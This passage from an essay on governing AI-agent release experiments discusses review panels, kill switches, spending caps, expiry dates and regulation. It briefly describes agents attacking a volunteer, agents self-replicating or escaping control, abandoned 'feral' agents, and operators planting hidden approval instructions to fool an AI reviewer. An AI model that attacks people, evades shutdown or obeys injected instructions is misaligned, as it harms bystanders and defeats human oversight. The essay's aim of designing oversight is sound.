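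An expiry date works even if nobody acts to shut an agent down. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that dormant agents in companies keep their credentials and access to systems. In a release experiment, the model account, server rentals and passwords should all expire by the study's final day, and the operator should need the panel's approval to extend them. Credentials that expire every few hours offer more protection, but a fixed final date is easy for even a small operator to arrange.

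Spending caps work best if the agent cannot change them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services that hold a wallet's key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and sign a payment only if it follows preset rules. Allen and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when its spending suddenly changes. Both safeguards matter more on a blockchain than with a credit card, because nobody can ordinarily reverse a blockchain payment.

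A spending cap can also limit replication. If one copy costs $40 a week to run and the weekly cap is $50, the agent cannot pay for a second copy at the same price. But the cap only limits spending from the wallet it is set on, so it cannot stop an agent from running on a server that an admirer provides for free, or from spreading to devices without paying for them.

A bond should cover the cost of removing agents from people's machines as well as the losses outsiders could suffer. At $50 of staff time per removal, the 35 removals in the earlier example would cost $1,750 and the 1,400 would cost $70,000. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal status so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They warn that full legal personhood could shield the people behind an agent, and they would still hold liable anyone who enables or profits from a release, especially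 anyone who left out required safeguards. A panel should likewise refuse any plan that makes the agent's own wallet the only source of compensation.

### When the hosts are in other countries

A panel in one country generally cannot order a host in another to switch off a machine. Qu and colleagues expect regulation based on location to be less effective against agents that can move between countries and pay through networks open to anyone. Financial regulators have a similar problem. According to Allen and colleagues, their rules apply mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and two agents that pay each other directly may never make that exchange.

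Prosecutors have sometimes charged the people behind such systems. Allen and colleagues discuss the American and Dutch cases over Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. The argument in those cases depended on the work of keeping the service running, not just on writing the original code. By that reasoning, an operator who pays the server bill every month is easier to hold responsible than one who launched an agent and then left it alone. If no person directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear who would be legally responsible.

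A panel can avoid part of this problem through contracts. It can require the operator to use only named hosts and suppliers, and to authorise each of them in advance to stop the agents at the panel's request. A host in Singapore would then be following its own customer's instructions, whether or not it recognised the panel's authority. This rules out anonymous computing markets and would prevent some experiments designed to study them. Researchers could still study those markets on a private replica, as they can with sniper bots.

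The options are much worse if a dangerous system is already replicating on its own. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report that explores countermeasures such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. These measures are meant for catastrophes rather than for agents that sell essays, and no review panel could order them.

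### Abandoned agents

An operator can also disappear. Hu and Fangting consider operators who die or lose their keys. They also consider agents run by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain, after its members have stopped voting. The agent may carry on as before, but nobody is left to notice or correct changes in its behaviour. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that survive in the wild. A feral agent might do harm by being good at making money, just as feral cats kill birds because they are good at hunting.

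The paper proposes a deliberately fictional remedy, a technical standard dated 2035 that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. It then describes ways to defeat the standard. Someone could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agents, or conceal a real death and keep the income. An heir could profit from having the owner killed. In the last round of attacks, an agent invents a human owner for itself and passes every check. Each fix requires more registrars, notaries and courts, which the blockchain was meant to make unnecessary.

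A panel can avoid most of these problems because the operator's successor does not need to inherit anything. The operator should name a person or institution who can stop the agents but cannot run them or take their money. A thief who faked the operator's death could then only shut the agents down. The successor should hold working credentials and take part in the shutdown test, and the panel should confirm every few months that it can still reach both the operator and the successor. If it can reach neither, the expiry dates end the experiment.

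Without such arrangements, stopping an abandoned agent could require the cooperation of an entire network. In 2016 an attacker began draining The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. To undo the damage, Ethereum's developers and users had to change the network's rules, and those who objected continued with the old version. Hu and Fangting expect people to settle for quarantine in most cases, with websites delisting the agent, stablecoin issuers freezing its funds, and data services refusing to supply it. Quarantine could greatly reduce the harm, but the agent could resume if someone restored its money and access.

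## Who should sit on the panel, and what powers does it need?

The panel needs members who can read an agent's logs, test its shutdown and estimate how much token buyers could lose. It also needs members who could be affected by a release, and the power to refuse a release or pause one within hours. The boards that review research on people, animals and genes are a good starting point for both membership and powers. The ethics boards that AI companies have created for themselves are mostly examples of what to avoid.

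### What each seat is for

The rules for existing boards set minimum membership requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets them for IRBs. For animal committees, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* gives the requirements under the Animal Welfare Act. The US Public Health Service requires more seats at institutions it funds, as NIH (2025) explains in the rules for its own committees. Biosafety committees follow the NIH Guidelines, and NIH's draft replacement would keep the same minimum size and number of outside members.

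| | IRB | IACUC | IBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Five | Three, or five with Public Health Service funding | Five |
| Required expertise | One scientist and one nonscientist, with knowledge of the relevant law and professional standards across the board | A veterinarian trained in laboratory animals; Public Health Service funding adds an animal researcher and a nonscientist | Expertise in the material under study and its risks, plus a biosafety officer for high-containment work |
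| Outside members | One | One, to represent the community's interest in the animals' care | Two, to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment |
| Conflicts of interest | The member may answer questions but not take part in the review | The same, and the member does not count towards the quorum | The same, but under the draft the member may count towards the quorum |

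Outside members have less influence than the table suggests. An IRB can meet when a majority of its members are present, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present can approve a study. On a board of five, three members make a quorum and two votes are enough. The nonscientist may be a university employee, so the board can approve a study while its only outside member is absent. On an animal committee, if nobody asks for a full review, one member chosen by the chair can approve the work. A panel should require an outside member at every vote on a Tier 3 or Tier 4 release.

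The veterinarian's seat is the most distinctive because this member shares responsibility for the animals rather than just reading about them. Jordan wants her "robot veterinarians" to have real power on the committee too. For release experiments, the equivalent is an engineer who has run agents for months and can tell an odd memory file from a dangerous one. This engineer might have asked OpenLife's researchers what effect they expected from deleting the clause against self-preservation. The engineer could also ask the panel's few questions about agent welfare, although Jordan would eventually give that job to a separate member who represents the AI.

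The panel should include a security engineer, whose role is like that of a biosafety officer who knows how organisms get out of laboratories. The engineer checks whether the test environment is actually closed and watches someone use the kill switch.

Under the NIH draft, a committee that reviews gene drives also needs someone who can assess ecological risk, since those organisms are meant to spread. An agent that sells tokens or trades is released into a market, so its panel needs a specialist who knows how speculators, snipers and scammers behave. Such a specialist would have asked Spore.fun's developers what would happen in the first few seconds after a launch.

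An IRB that often reviews research on children, prisoners or other people who are easy to pressure must consider including someone who has worked with them. An agent may contact such people even if no one planned it, so its review panel could include someone who has handled fraud complaints at a bank or consumer agency. That person would know who tends to send money to strangers who ask for it, and how hard it is to get the money back.

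The nonscientist's contribution is harder to define. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi suggests a lawyer, librarian, homemaker or member of the clergy for its animal committee. Such a person can read an agent's planned messages as a recipient would and say whether they are misleading. Specialists who have spent years with language models are poor judges of this.

The outside seat must go to someone independent of the field. NIH bars anyone who has ever used laboratory animals from the outside seat on its own animal committees. A panel could exclude people who have released agents or worked for companies that sell them.

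Biosafety committees take their outside members from the surrounding community, but a release experiment has no local community. One experiment may affect matplotlib's volunteers, and the next may affect a Reddit forum's moderators. The community that the agents will enter should therefore choose one panel member for each proposal. If an experiment has no single host community, a group that represents email users or small investors could choose instead.

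Jordan proposes at least seven human members, including at least one from outside the institution. Seven would be enough here too: the two engineers, the market specialist, the fraud specialist, two lay members and the host's representative. Three of the seven would then come from outside the relevant professions. Small releases in Tier 2 would still need only one or two panel members to review them. On the animal committees, any member can call for a review by the full committee, which is a useful safeguard when reviews are delegated in this way.

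Tokens create a conflict of interest that the existing rules were not written to address. Panel members will know about a launch before it is public, so they could buy early. They and their immediate families should not own or trade any token connected with a proposal until the study is over.

The public should know who sits on the panel. NIH has posted the names of biosafety committee members since June 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, and proposes to have institutions keep the lists on their own websites. But because an agent has already attacked a volunteer for turning it down, the panel should issue refusals in its own name, without saying who drafted them.

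### Choosing the members

An institution that picks its own reviewers can pick agreeable ones. The chief executive of an American research facility appoints every member of the committee that reviews its animal experiments. This works tolerably well at a large university, where government inspectors can visit and no single project matters much. At a start-up with one product, the chief executive would have a stronger reason to choose lenient reviewers, because the panel could stop that product.

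Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), suggest that companies use a separate committee to choose the first members and then let the board choose their successors. Meta did roughly this with its Oversight Board, which decides whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove or keep particular posts. Its members serve three-year terms and can renew twice. A board that chooses its own successors is harder for the company to steer, but it may keep choosing people like its current members.

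Selection by lot avoids both problems. In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, Conti and Seele propose "qualified informed lotteries", which combine random selection with public deliberation like that of citizens' assemblies. They hope this will reduce lobbying and stop companies from using ethics boards for show.

Choosing panel members by lottery would make a majority with conflicts of interest unlikely, but it wouldn't keep out every conflicted member. Suppose a fifth of the qualified candidates have financial ties to companies that sell agents. A company choosing seven members could pick all of them from that fifth. If a lottery picks seven from a large pool, the chance that four or more have such ties is about 3%, but the chance that at least one does is 79% (1 − 0.8^7), so the panel would still have to check for conflicts. A lottery also can't guarantee that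 anyone on the panel understands wallets. It is better suited to filling the lay seats and to deciding which member handles a small application, so that operators can't choose a lenient one.

Researchers who run similar experiments would understand the proposals best, but people who build artificial life tend to want to see what it does next, and in a small field they may be reviewing a friend or a rival. The panel could let them advise without a vote, as IRBs and animal committees can do with outside experts.

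Letting token holders vote is a bad way to approve an experiment, because they profit if it goes ahead. Their ideas can still help design one, and Spore.fun took proposals from its community for Eve's line of agents. Suppose someone owns 1% of a token with a market value of $500,000 and is voting on whether the agents may post without approval. If a yes vote would raise the price by 20%, that person gains $1,000 on paper. If the posts then cost strangers $50,000, the token holder pays none of it. A scandal could ruin the token, which gives holders some reason to be careful, but they can sell before the scandal breaks.

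Token votes can also be bought. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough cryptocurrency to win a vote at Beanstalk, a stablecoin project, and passed a proposal that handed over its funds. The attacker repaid the loan in the same transaction, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The panel should hear from token holders because an experiment can hurt them, but they should not have a vote.

The best arrangement is probably a mix of selection methods. A body that does not run release experiments, such as a group of universities and consumer organisations, could appoint the four specialists. A lottery among screened volunteers could fill the lay seats, and each host would name its own representative.

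### Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google shut the council down little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

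Schuett and colleagues blame the appointments for the failure of Google's AI ethics council, and a separate selection committee might well have foreseen the problem. It would still have had to decide whether the council should include prominent conservatives, a question with no neutral answer. A panel that reviews agent releases has an easier task because it judges the risks of particular releases rather than what technology should do for society. The Google case offers little evidence about voting rules or budgets because the council ended before it used either.

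Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board had eleven members and lasted about three years. Each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and there were only two official meetings a year. In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and a majority voted against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced without consulting the board that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project at about the same time.

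The resignations from Axon's board may have had more effect than the board's advice, but members can resign only once. The board's replacement gives feedback on a limited number of products.

### What would have made Axon listen?

A binding vote is the obvious remedy, and Schuett and colleagues explain that a company can give an external board this power by contract. In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only AI ethics board they knew of that had it. A company could still ignore a binding decision, and the worst legal consequence is usually that it owes money for breaking the contract.

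A binding vote on the police trial would not have covered the school drones, because Axon never put them to a vote. The contract would also have needed to require Axon to submit every new plan of that kind. A panel's agreement with an operator should therefore cover all the operator's releases during a fixed period, including ones the operator considers too minor to mention.

A panel can have more practical leverage than a contract provides. It could hold the operator's deposit and control one of the passwords or keys that the agents need to run. An operator who ignored a refusal would then be unable to run the agents. This works only if the agents depend on that password or key, so the panel should use the shutdown test to check that they do.

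Schuett and colleagues mention that a company could let its directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. This would be a weak safeguard at a start-up whose three directors all own shares and usually agree. The rule for animal research committees is better. Officials at the research facility may block work that the committee has approved, but they may not approve work that it has rejected.

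The panel should also have to explain its decisions. When an IRB or an animal committee rejects a project, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. Animal committees must also include minority views in their inspection reports. They may not use their regulatory powers to dictate how scientists design their research, and the panel should accept a similar limit. It can bar agents from selling tokens, but it should not replace the operator's research question with one it finds more interesting.

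### Access, money and dismissal

A board can't object to a plan it doesn't know about. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may also leave out awkward facts, delay an answer or hide the important part in a long document. They recommend that boards combine several sources of information and build relationships with a few employees they trust.

Existing review boards have strong oversight rights. An IRB can observe the research itself or have someone else observe it. An animal committee inspects facilities at least every six months, reviews complaints from the public, and investigates them if necessary. For a release experiment, the panel should have read-only access to the logs from the first day and should sometimes read a randomly chosen week of them closely. It should also be able to speak to staff without their manager in the room. Someone like Scott Shambaugh could then have complained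 to the panel, which could have checked his complaint against the logs.

Animal research committees can suspend work only after a quorum has met and voted, which is too slow. Few committees could have met before the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack. Any one panel member should therefore be able to pause an experiment for 24 hours, after which it resumes unless the others vote to extend the pause. A member with a grudge could abuse this power, so nobody should be able to use it twice for the same reason.

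A company can also weaken a board less visibly, through its funding. Meta gives its Oversight Board about $20 million a year through a trust, which it funds several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta therefore can't easily punish the board for an unwelcome decision by immediately cutting off its money, but Meta appoints the trustees and will eventually have to decide whether to renew the funding.

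A panel for release experiments would be too small for such arrangements, and Jordan suggests review fees as a possible source of income. The danger is that a panel that depends on fees will want operators to come back. Operators should pay before the review begins, and the fee should be the same whether the panel approves or refuses. Someone other than the panel's members should keep the money.

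Schuett and colleagues would allow a board member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for how the member decided a case. This is sensible, but it would not have protected Google's council, because the company dismissed all of its members at once. A company can disband an internal board whenever it likes. The panel therefore needs to be a separate legal body with its own money, and an operator who ends the agreement should have to stop its agents first.

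### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

In 2019, Harvard University set up an independent advisory committee for SCoPEx, a planned experiment that no existing board clearly covered. SCoPEx was designed to study solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A balloon would release up to two kilograms of a material such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, about 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved.

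The first flight was to take place in June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. It would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles. In February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the Nordic countries and Russia, joined three Swedish environmental groups in an open letter calling for the flight to be cancelled. They objected that the researchers had arranged it without consulting the Saami or the Swedish authorities, and that the advisory committee had no Swedish members. They also opposed the technology itself, which they thought could have catastrophic consequences and weaken efforts to cut emissions.

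At the end of March the committee advised Harvard to suspend the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

The flight posed almost no physical danger to anyone in Kiruna. A supporter of the research could fairly say that people blocked a harmless equipment test because they disliked what might come of it. An IRB must leave their kind of objection out of its risk assessment, because it concerns the long-range effects of the knowledge. But the Saami Council had a reasonable point about timing. If a team consults people after it has chosen a site, hired a launch company and set a date, it is asking them to approve a finished plan.

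The case also shows how much an advisory committee can achieve without binding powers. Harvard followed the advice, partly because ignoring it would have been embarrassing and partly because the launch company had already become afraid to go ahead. A panel should not expect advice alone to work as well on an anonymous operator, who has no reputation to protect.

If a community does not want agents on its own platform, its refusal should be final. If a group objects that the research will lead to dangerous developments, the panel should consider the argument and answer it in public, but the objection should not be an automatic veto. Otherwise, any organised group could stop any experiment anywhere. These two kinds of objection are hard to separate for self-replicating agents, because a method that works will be available to everyone, and the community hosting the experiment cannot consent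 on everyone's behalf.

### ARIA's committee

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has tried a different arrangement for its £57 million programme on ways to cool the climate. In May 2025 it announced 21 projects, including plans for up to five small outdoor experiments. An independent committee chaired by Piers Forster, a climate scientist at the University of Leeds, oversees the programme. Before an outdoor experiment can begin, the researchers must publish an assessment of its environmental effects and consult local people.

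This improves on SCoPEx in two ways. Every team must consult before its experiment, so nobody has to write an open letter to get a hearing. One committee also covers the whole programme, so its members can compare projects and apply what they learn from one to the next, and they learn faster than a panel that sees only one release a year.

As the funder, ARIA can refuse to pay for an experiment, which is a more reliable sanction than a critical report. But its committee only advises, and ARIA chose the programme, appointed the committee and has an interest in the programme's success. A foundation or AI company that funds release experiments could copy ARIA's rules on consultation but should let someone else appoint the reviewers.

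### Could AI systems do the reviewing?

AI agents are faster and more plentiful than human reviewers. Jordan suggested in 2019 that AI systems might one day review AI research, once people had agreed on principles and programmed the systems to follow them.

An AI system would be most useful for questions with definite answers. It could check whether the spending limit in the application matches the one in the code, or whether the operator has forgotten to mention top-ups. It could also read far more than people can, such as all 30,000 messages from the start-up's twenty agents.

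Other questions, such as whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk to strangers, call for judgement. Using several AI reviewers would not make up for weak judgement. If three reviewers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right only about 65% of the time. Three copies of the same model would gain even less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

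Operators would soon learto tailor their applications to an automated reviewer. They could hide instructions in an application telling the reviewer to approve it. They could also run the same model privately and keep rewording a bad plan until it passed. If the reviewer wrongly passes 5% of bad plans, and the result for each version is independent, an operator who tries twenty versions has a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance that at least one will pass. The company that supplies the reviewing model may also supply the agents and earn money every time they run.

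The panel should treat an AI system like an outside consultant, who can point out problems but not vote. Before using one, the panel should add faults to old applications and count how many of those faults the system finds. The human members should take the same test, so the panel can see whether the system finds faults they miss.

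## Who could require review, and is it worth the cost?

Employers, funders, publishers, infrastructure companies and governments could each require review, but none of them reaches every operator. Infrastructure companies, which supply agents with models, servers, payments and accounts, come closest to reaching them all, but have little commercial reason to turn customers away. Funders offer the best working example of required review. Whether review is worth the trouble depends mostly on how much outsiders could lose and how many operators would hide their experiments rather than apply.

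### Five sources of pressure

| Who requires review | Operators it reaches | Sanction | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Staff and students of universities and companies | Discipline, dismissal, loss of accounts and equipment | Leave, or run the agent privately |
| Funder | People who apply for grants | No money | Use savings, investors' money or the agents' own earnings |
| Conference or journal | People who want to publish there | Rejection or retraction | Post the results online, or don't write any |
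| Infrastructure company | Almost anyone who rents a model, a server or an account | Closing the account | Switch suppliers, run a local model, or disguise what the agent is for |
| Government | Whoever the law names, mostly within its territory | Fines, court orders, prosecution | Stay under the thresholds, move abroad or stay anonymous |

An employer can demand more than the law does. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, point out that American universities choose to send research without federal funding to their review boards. By 2006, at least 174 institutions had declined to extend the federal rules to such work. Some companies also review their own research. Microsoft Research has had an ethics programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities as well as individuals. But outsiders can rarely tell how well a company's committee works. The Ada Lovelace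 Institute, a British research body, found a lack of transparency among the problems with corporate committees, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Employers also lose authority over researchers who leave, as happened to the University of Zurich with the Reddit experiment.

Conferences and journals usually act too late. By the time the Zurich team gave up its paper and the Minnesota researchers withdrew theirs, the experiments had already harmed Reddit's users and Linux's maintainers. Publishers have more influence if they require a step before the research begins. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that had not been entered in a public registry. Deborah Zarin and colleagues counted 13,153 trials on the main American registry that May and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. AI conferences could similarly require a dated registry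 entry before a release experiment begins. Academics would comply because they need publications, but Tally's operator doesn't need them and could ignore the rule.

Funders have the simplest sanction, withdrawing a grant, but it is weaker when agents can earn and spend money. Spore.fun raised money from token buyers, so its developers had no grant to lose. Funders would have even less influence if agents learned to earn enough to cover their own costs.

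Infrastructure companies could reach operators nobody else can. The anonymous person behind MJ Rathbun had no known employer, grant or plan to publish, but still needed language models and a GitHub account. A payment company could ask for a registry number before letting an agent take money from strangers, and checking the number would cost almost nothing.

A supplier would have trouble identifying experiments because it sees customers' requests and payments but not their purposes. An agent in an experiment looks much like one that answers email for a shop, especially if the experiment's operator spreads the requests over several suppliers, as Rathbun's did. A supplier that refused unreviewed experiments might also lose customers to one that accepted them, so the rule would work best if the main suppliers adopted it together or a law required it. Customers would need a quick way to appeal,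 because closing an account by mistake could cut off a legitimate business from its income.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has made grants conditional on a review of risks to society since 2020. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, explain that they chose funding because most AI research at Stanford never goes to the review board, while researchers are often looking for money. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI):

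1. Researchers submit a short statement with their proposal, often about a page. It describes the risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and the design choices that will reduce them.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from its general field and one with a different perspective. They comment and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals.
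4. The panel passes some proposals with comments and asks other teams to reply. The exchange continues by email or in meetings until the panel is satisfied or concludes that it cannot support the project.
5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the programme takes the final decision and releases the money.

According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the panel's exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a reply on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every proposal.

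One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which a repressive employer could use to monitor staff. The team's first statement offered little beyond a promise to take privacy seriously. After meeting with one of the panel's chairs, the researchers agreed to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. An employer who bought the technology could ignore this substantive commitment.

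Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small grants and heard back from 23 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, although roughly eight of 26 would do so only if the programme required it. About 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, but with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers named a specific change they had made, and one was considering a new central research question.

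The survey measured researchers' opinions, and nobody followed the projects to see whether they hurt fewer people than they would have without the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how seriously the researchers took ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because the programme included the review. Even the finding that 73% expected less public criticism is more about a project's reputation than its effects.

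The panel's comments are the most concrete evidence. On 26 of the 35 small grants, the reviewers raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. A second reader with a different background evidently notices risks that researchers leave out, though some of them may never have led to harm.

The ESR has continued to operate, and by November 2024 it had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The risks raised most often were bias (in 80% of HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). In one case, researchers planning software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel for more help. The panel then began developing a framework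 to prevent the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires the statement for grants of up to $75,000, but only Stanford affiliates can apply. Funders can run ethics checks on a much larger scale. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, the European Union's former research programme put every proposal in line for funding through an ethics procedure. Staff cleared some of the simple cases, and two or more outside experts screened the rest.

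The ESR would need some changes before it could review release experiments. Its panel leaves harm to research participants to the IRB and concentrates on what might happen once a technology spreads, so neither might consider harm to a stranger who receives an agent's email during the study. The panel also has the most influence before the programme pays out the grant. After that, the plan was to review each project once a year as part of its grant report, but OpenLife's researchers made their most important changes within about six weeks.

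### Do the new state laws reach small operators?

Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, and none would require review of the small releases described so far. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers who have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Only the largest companies train at that scale. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

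Renting such a model does not make someone a developer, and fine-tuning one does so only if that person also uses more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore does not cover Tally's operator, the Spore.fun team or the OpenLife researchers. The legislature chose this limit to avoid burdening smaller companies, but added that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California might then need another law.

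The definition of catastrophic risk includes acts by agents without meaningful human oversight that would be extortion or theft, including theft by false pretences, if a person did them. But a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The start-up's twenty token-selling agents could cost outsiders $800,000. The damage threshold is 1,250 times that amount, so the definition would not cover them.

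The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and exempts accredited universities in the state doing academic research on AI models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, the same day Illinois's SB 315 takes effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law largely follows the other two but adds annual independent audits for large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

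These laws may still help indirectly, because operators who rent a company's models may get safer ones if the company has to study how those models could escape control. Even with a safer model, someone still has to decide whether an agent should email 300 strangers.

A law aimed at release experiments would have to define what it covers by what agents do, such as taking payments or copying themselves, rather than by the computing used to train a model. In the United States, it might also face a constitutional objection. Morris and colleagues quote the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who argued that the government cannot order researchers without federal grants to stop talking to people or publishing what they learn. An operator could make the same argument against a rule that required approval before an agent posted anything. Courts have not settled how far free-speech rights extend to an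 agent's posts. A law that regulated the sale of tokens or the renting of servers would probably be easier to defend.

### Would a decentralised registry bind anyone?

Some blockchain developers want to regulate agents without relying on a government or company. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a system built around a global registry on a blockchain. Each agent would have a digital identity linked to its record of audits and performance. It would also receive certificates that nobody could transfer, and would lose them if it broke the rules.

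ETHOS sorts agents into four risk tiers. It would ban those that pose an unacceptable risk, such as manipulative systems and agents for mass surveillance. High-risk agents, in fields such as medicine and finance, would face audits and continuous monitoring. Moderate-risk agents, such as those in customer service, would have to tell users what they are and pass checks on privacy and bias. Developers could certify compliance themselves for minimal-risk agents, such as personal assistants and recreational AI.

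Enforcement would be largely automatic. Data services would report on each agent's behaviour. Other participants would stake tokens to check the reports, and would lose them if they approved false ones. Programs on the blockchain would then move the agent to another tier, penalise it or freeze it. Developers, regulators, ethicists and users would vote on the rules, and the votes of relevant experts would count for more. Chaffer and colleagues also propose online courts, special legal entities for agents and compulsory insurance. They present all of this as a concept and have not tested it.

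A registered operator would have something to lose, but Rathbun's operator could have chosen not to register. An unregistered agent has no certificate to revoke, and a program on a blockchain cannot freeze an agent on a private server. The ban on the most dangerous agents has the same weakness, since whoever builds one is unlikely to register it. ETHOS would bind people who decline to join only if hosts, payment services and websites refused to deal with unregistered agents. They would then be enforcing the rules, and they could do it just as well with an ordinary database as with a blockchain.

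Registered agents could also end up in the wrong tier. OpenLife and Rathbun ran on software for personal assistants, which are in the lowest tier, and their operators would have certified themselves. ETHOS is supposed to correct such mistakes as evidence comes in, but a blog post attacking a volunteer, for example, wouldn't change an agent's tier until someone reported it.

Permanent records would make it hard for an operator to hide what an agent did. But ETHOS would also record the inputs behind each decision, so a bystander's angry email could stay on the blockchain permanently, even if only in encrypted form.

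### The case against review

Critics of review boards tell many stories about delay. In 2006 Evan Morris, a brain-imaging researcher then at Indiana University, wanted his students to watch him take part as a subject in his own study of alcohol. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and it approved the plan only after the course had ended. Years later at Yale, he told the board that a new scanner had replaced an old one. A reviewer advised him to see another committee if he also planned to replace a different kind of scanner, though he had no such plan.

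Morris and three colleagues, including the psychiatrist Sally Satel, argue in *Science Is the Thing* that boards now try to remove every risk and to protect the institution from criticism, and that this harms science far more than it benefits subjects. Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist, makes a related argument about medicine in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023): if a board delays a trial of a treatment that works, patients who would have received it sooner may die, and nobody counts those deaths against the board.

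Boards also disagree with one another. Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics for American veterans and described the process in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time, or nearly 110 hours per clinic.

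Scope creep is harder to measure, but a case from Michigan shows the danger. In the 2000s, intensive care units there used a short checklist to prevent infections from catheters, and infection rates fell by as much as two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials decided that the project was human-subjects research that had not been properly reviewed. The researchers stopped collecting data until the officials relented early the next year. A panel for agents could expand its scope in the same way, from experiments in which agents sell tokens to strangers to any business with a chatbot.

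There is also little evidence that boards prevent harm. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady examined 43 studies in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011). The studies found that boards varied in how they applied the rules, how long they took and what they decided, but none evaluated whether review was effective. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that federal officials look into how to measure how well boards protect people.

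Finally, strict review could push work towards operators nobody reviews, such as a university team's start-up partners or hobbyists using false names.

### How well do the objections apply to agents?

Self-experiments are good examples for arguing against review, because the person at risk designed the study and knew more about it than the board did. Release experiments are nearly the opposite. Shambaugh, for example, had never heard of the experiment that harmed him. Respect for a subject's own choice is therefore a reason to give bystanders some protection, since they have made no choice.

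Whitney's argument is also weaker here. Launching Spore.fun a month earlier would not have saved any lives. A delay could matter more for a study of how agents defraud people, since the results might help banks stop real frauds. A panel could review such studies first.

Morris and colleagues would keep review boards. They propose a Mudd Code of ten principles covering transparency, the justification of risk judgments and limits on how far a board should go to reduce risk. A panel could adopt these principles from the start. If it published its decisions and had to state the harm each condition was meant to prevent, applicants could see whether it treated similar cases alike. A single panel that reviewed many releases would also avoid the disagreements between boards that Green and colleagues encountered, though such disagreements could arise if a second panel opened.

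The lack of evidence that review boards work is the hardest objection to answer. It does not mean that they fail, because almost everyone doing federally funded research on people has to use one, which leaves no obvious comparison group. But the cases from AI offer only modest support for review. It is easy to say afterwards that a reviewer would have foreseen the snipers on Spore.fun. The Zurich committee reviewed its experiment in advance and still failed to stop the deception.

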